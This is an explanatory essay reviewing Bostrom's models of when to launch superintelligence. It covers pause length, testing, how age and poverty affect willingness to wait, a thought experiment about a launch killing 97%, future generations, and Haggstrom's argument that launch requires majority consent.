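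If people have a 3% time preference and expect life to be twice as good after the launch, the first stage is worth waiting through while the risk is above 3%, and the second while it is above 12%. Once the risk is falling at a rate of only 5%, waiting is worth it only if the risk is above 37%. Suppose the risk is 30% when developers finish the system, and the first stage lasts four months. Research lowers the risk to 20% by the end of that stage and to 15% a year later. Further progress is too slow to be worth waiting for, so the best pause is 16 months.

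In many of his scenarios, Bostrom finds that people should also hurry to reach this period, because research is more productive then. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system would normally be five years away, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years, including any pause.

The rates are guesses, and the advice depends on them. If research on the finished system reduced the risk by only 5% a year from the beginning, people facing a 30% risk should not pause at all. Hurrying is also dangerous if the pause then fails to happen, because the system in the example above would launch at a 30% risk instead of 15%. Bostrom thinks a developer that is ahead of its rivals could use its lead to take precautions, but he puts current leads at a few months, much less than 16 months. A longer pause would probably need an agreement between rivals.

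Bostrom worries that under such agreements, work might move to secret or military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be sudden and more dangerous. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But some of the same worries count against his advice, since countries that hurry towards superintelligence may find it harder to trust each other when it is time to stop.

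Testing can help people decide how long to pause. In Bostrom's testing model, the system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels between 1% and 99%, with an average of 50%. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The average risk is therefore 40% by the first test, and the estimate drops to 24% if the system passes or rises to 64% if it fails. One test can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but a series of failures is strong evidence of serious danger. Bostrom finds that the best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and delay after failures. The tests are useless if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results.

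### Who should want to wait

People's interest in waiting depends on how long they expect to live. In the first timing model, with the risk falling by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another ten years should accept a 48% risk at launch, while someone who expects another sixty should accept only 13%. In reality the difference is even greater, because a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already faces a mortality rate as low as the one Bostrom expects after the launch, so for now she can wait without reducing her life expectancy.

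People who are poor or miserable also have more to gain and less to lose. Bostrom therefore thinks the best launch date is probably earlier for a prioritarian, someone who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. He reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so their age isn't a reason for them to prefer a later date.

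It is less obvious whether the old are worse off than the young, because they have fewer years left but have already had more. Bostrom denies that the years a person has already had should weaken their claim to more life. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely from having lived for less time.

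Another view is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. This would justify a much later launch, since the young could lose decades they would otherwise expect, with little gain to older people. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth prolonging because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but not that they would value another thousand years.

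Many old people also care about their grandchildren and might want to wait for their sake. Bostrom answers that younger people care about their parents and grandparents and might want to launch sooner to help them. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

### Killing 97% to save 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. As one reader pointed out, this has the alarming consequence that a launch that kills nearly everyone can count as slightly better than no launch under the simple model. If a launch killed 97% of the world's 8.2 billion people and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, the survivors would have 344 billion years of life between them, compared with 328 billion for the whole population if nobody launched.

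Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out risk aversion and how benefits are distributed, which he considers later. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery might be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were equally good. A lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, whereas in his model everyone survives or nobody does.

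The difference in inequality is real, but the point about killing is less convincing because somebody has to decide to launch the system knowing it might kill everyone. The problem remains in the later models, where launching at a 19% risk of killing everyone is as bad as a launch that is certain to kill 1.5 billion people and succeeds for the rest. As with Jones's models, anyone who agrees with Parfit about extinction should think the gamble is worse.

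### Adding future generations

Bostrom has put off an analysis that includes all possible future people, and has said he might never complete it. Binder's simpler 2021 model, which he cites, gives some idea of the likely result. In that model, the drawback of waiting is the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause before the launch. The best time to launch is when the yearly risk of such extinction equals the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success.

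Suppose the other causes carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and research again lowers the risk from AI by 10% of its current level each year. People should then launch when the risk from AI is about 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that takes 38 years, about four times as long as in Bostrom's first timing model. The wait is far shorter than the millions of years of delay that one percentage point of survival would justify on the total view, because the risk from AI soon becomes so small that another year of research barely lowers it.

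Someone who cares mostly about existing people, but a little about the future, could compromise by waiting longer. One reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50%, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of nine and launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. Even a little concern for the future can therefore change Bostrom's answer considerably, because near the best launch date, a moderate sacrifice by people alive today greatly reduces the risk of extinction.

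Some readers thought the exercise monstrous and compared the person-affecting view to the attitude of someone who would kill others to save himself. That is unfair, since the view gives every existing person's life equal weight. Bostrom said he did not endorse it as the whole truth about ethics, but thought it might be part of a more complex view and worth studying separately. He could have made this clearer. In the working paper, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people would have a higher life expectancy if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in a version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion site, only that this "becomes plausible".

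### What people want, and whether anyone asked them

Even if only existing people count, they may want things besides long and pleasant lives. Many want humanity to continue after them, as Scheffler argued, and on a desire theory of welfare it is bad for them if humanity doesn't continue. Bostrom mentions such preferences but doesn't include them in his models.

The effect of caring about humanity's survival depends on how strong that concern is. Suppose a woman would give up the rest of her natural life, another 40 years, to ensure that humanity survived. Adding that value to the simple model lowers the limit on acceptable risk only from 97% to 94%. If she values humanity's survival as much as living for 1,400 years, the limit falls to 49%. So an ordinary concern for the future makes little difference if a very long life is worth 35 times as much as a normal one.

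Some launches could also have outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If such an outcome were as bad as a successful launch is good, each percentage point of its probability would lower the acceptable risk of extinction by two points.

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that most people have anything like the preferences in the models. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would think the question mad rather than name a figure, even one as low as 1%. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey to settle the matter, but Haggstrom's guess is consistent with the small interest that most people show in radical life extension.

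Haggstrom therefore argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not ask for everyone's consent, since that would amount to a ban. He calls it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery strengthens this objection. A surgeon may not operate on a heart patient without her consent merely because the operation would raise her life expectancy, and here the operation would be on everyone at once. But a majority that refused would also be deciding for other people, including patients who will die without a cure and would gladly take the risk. A majority might well refuse, since about half of the world's people are under 31 and most of them have time to wait.
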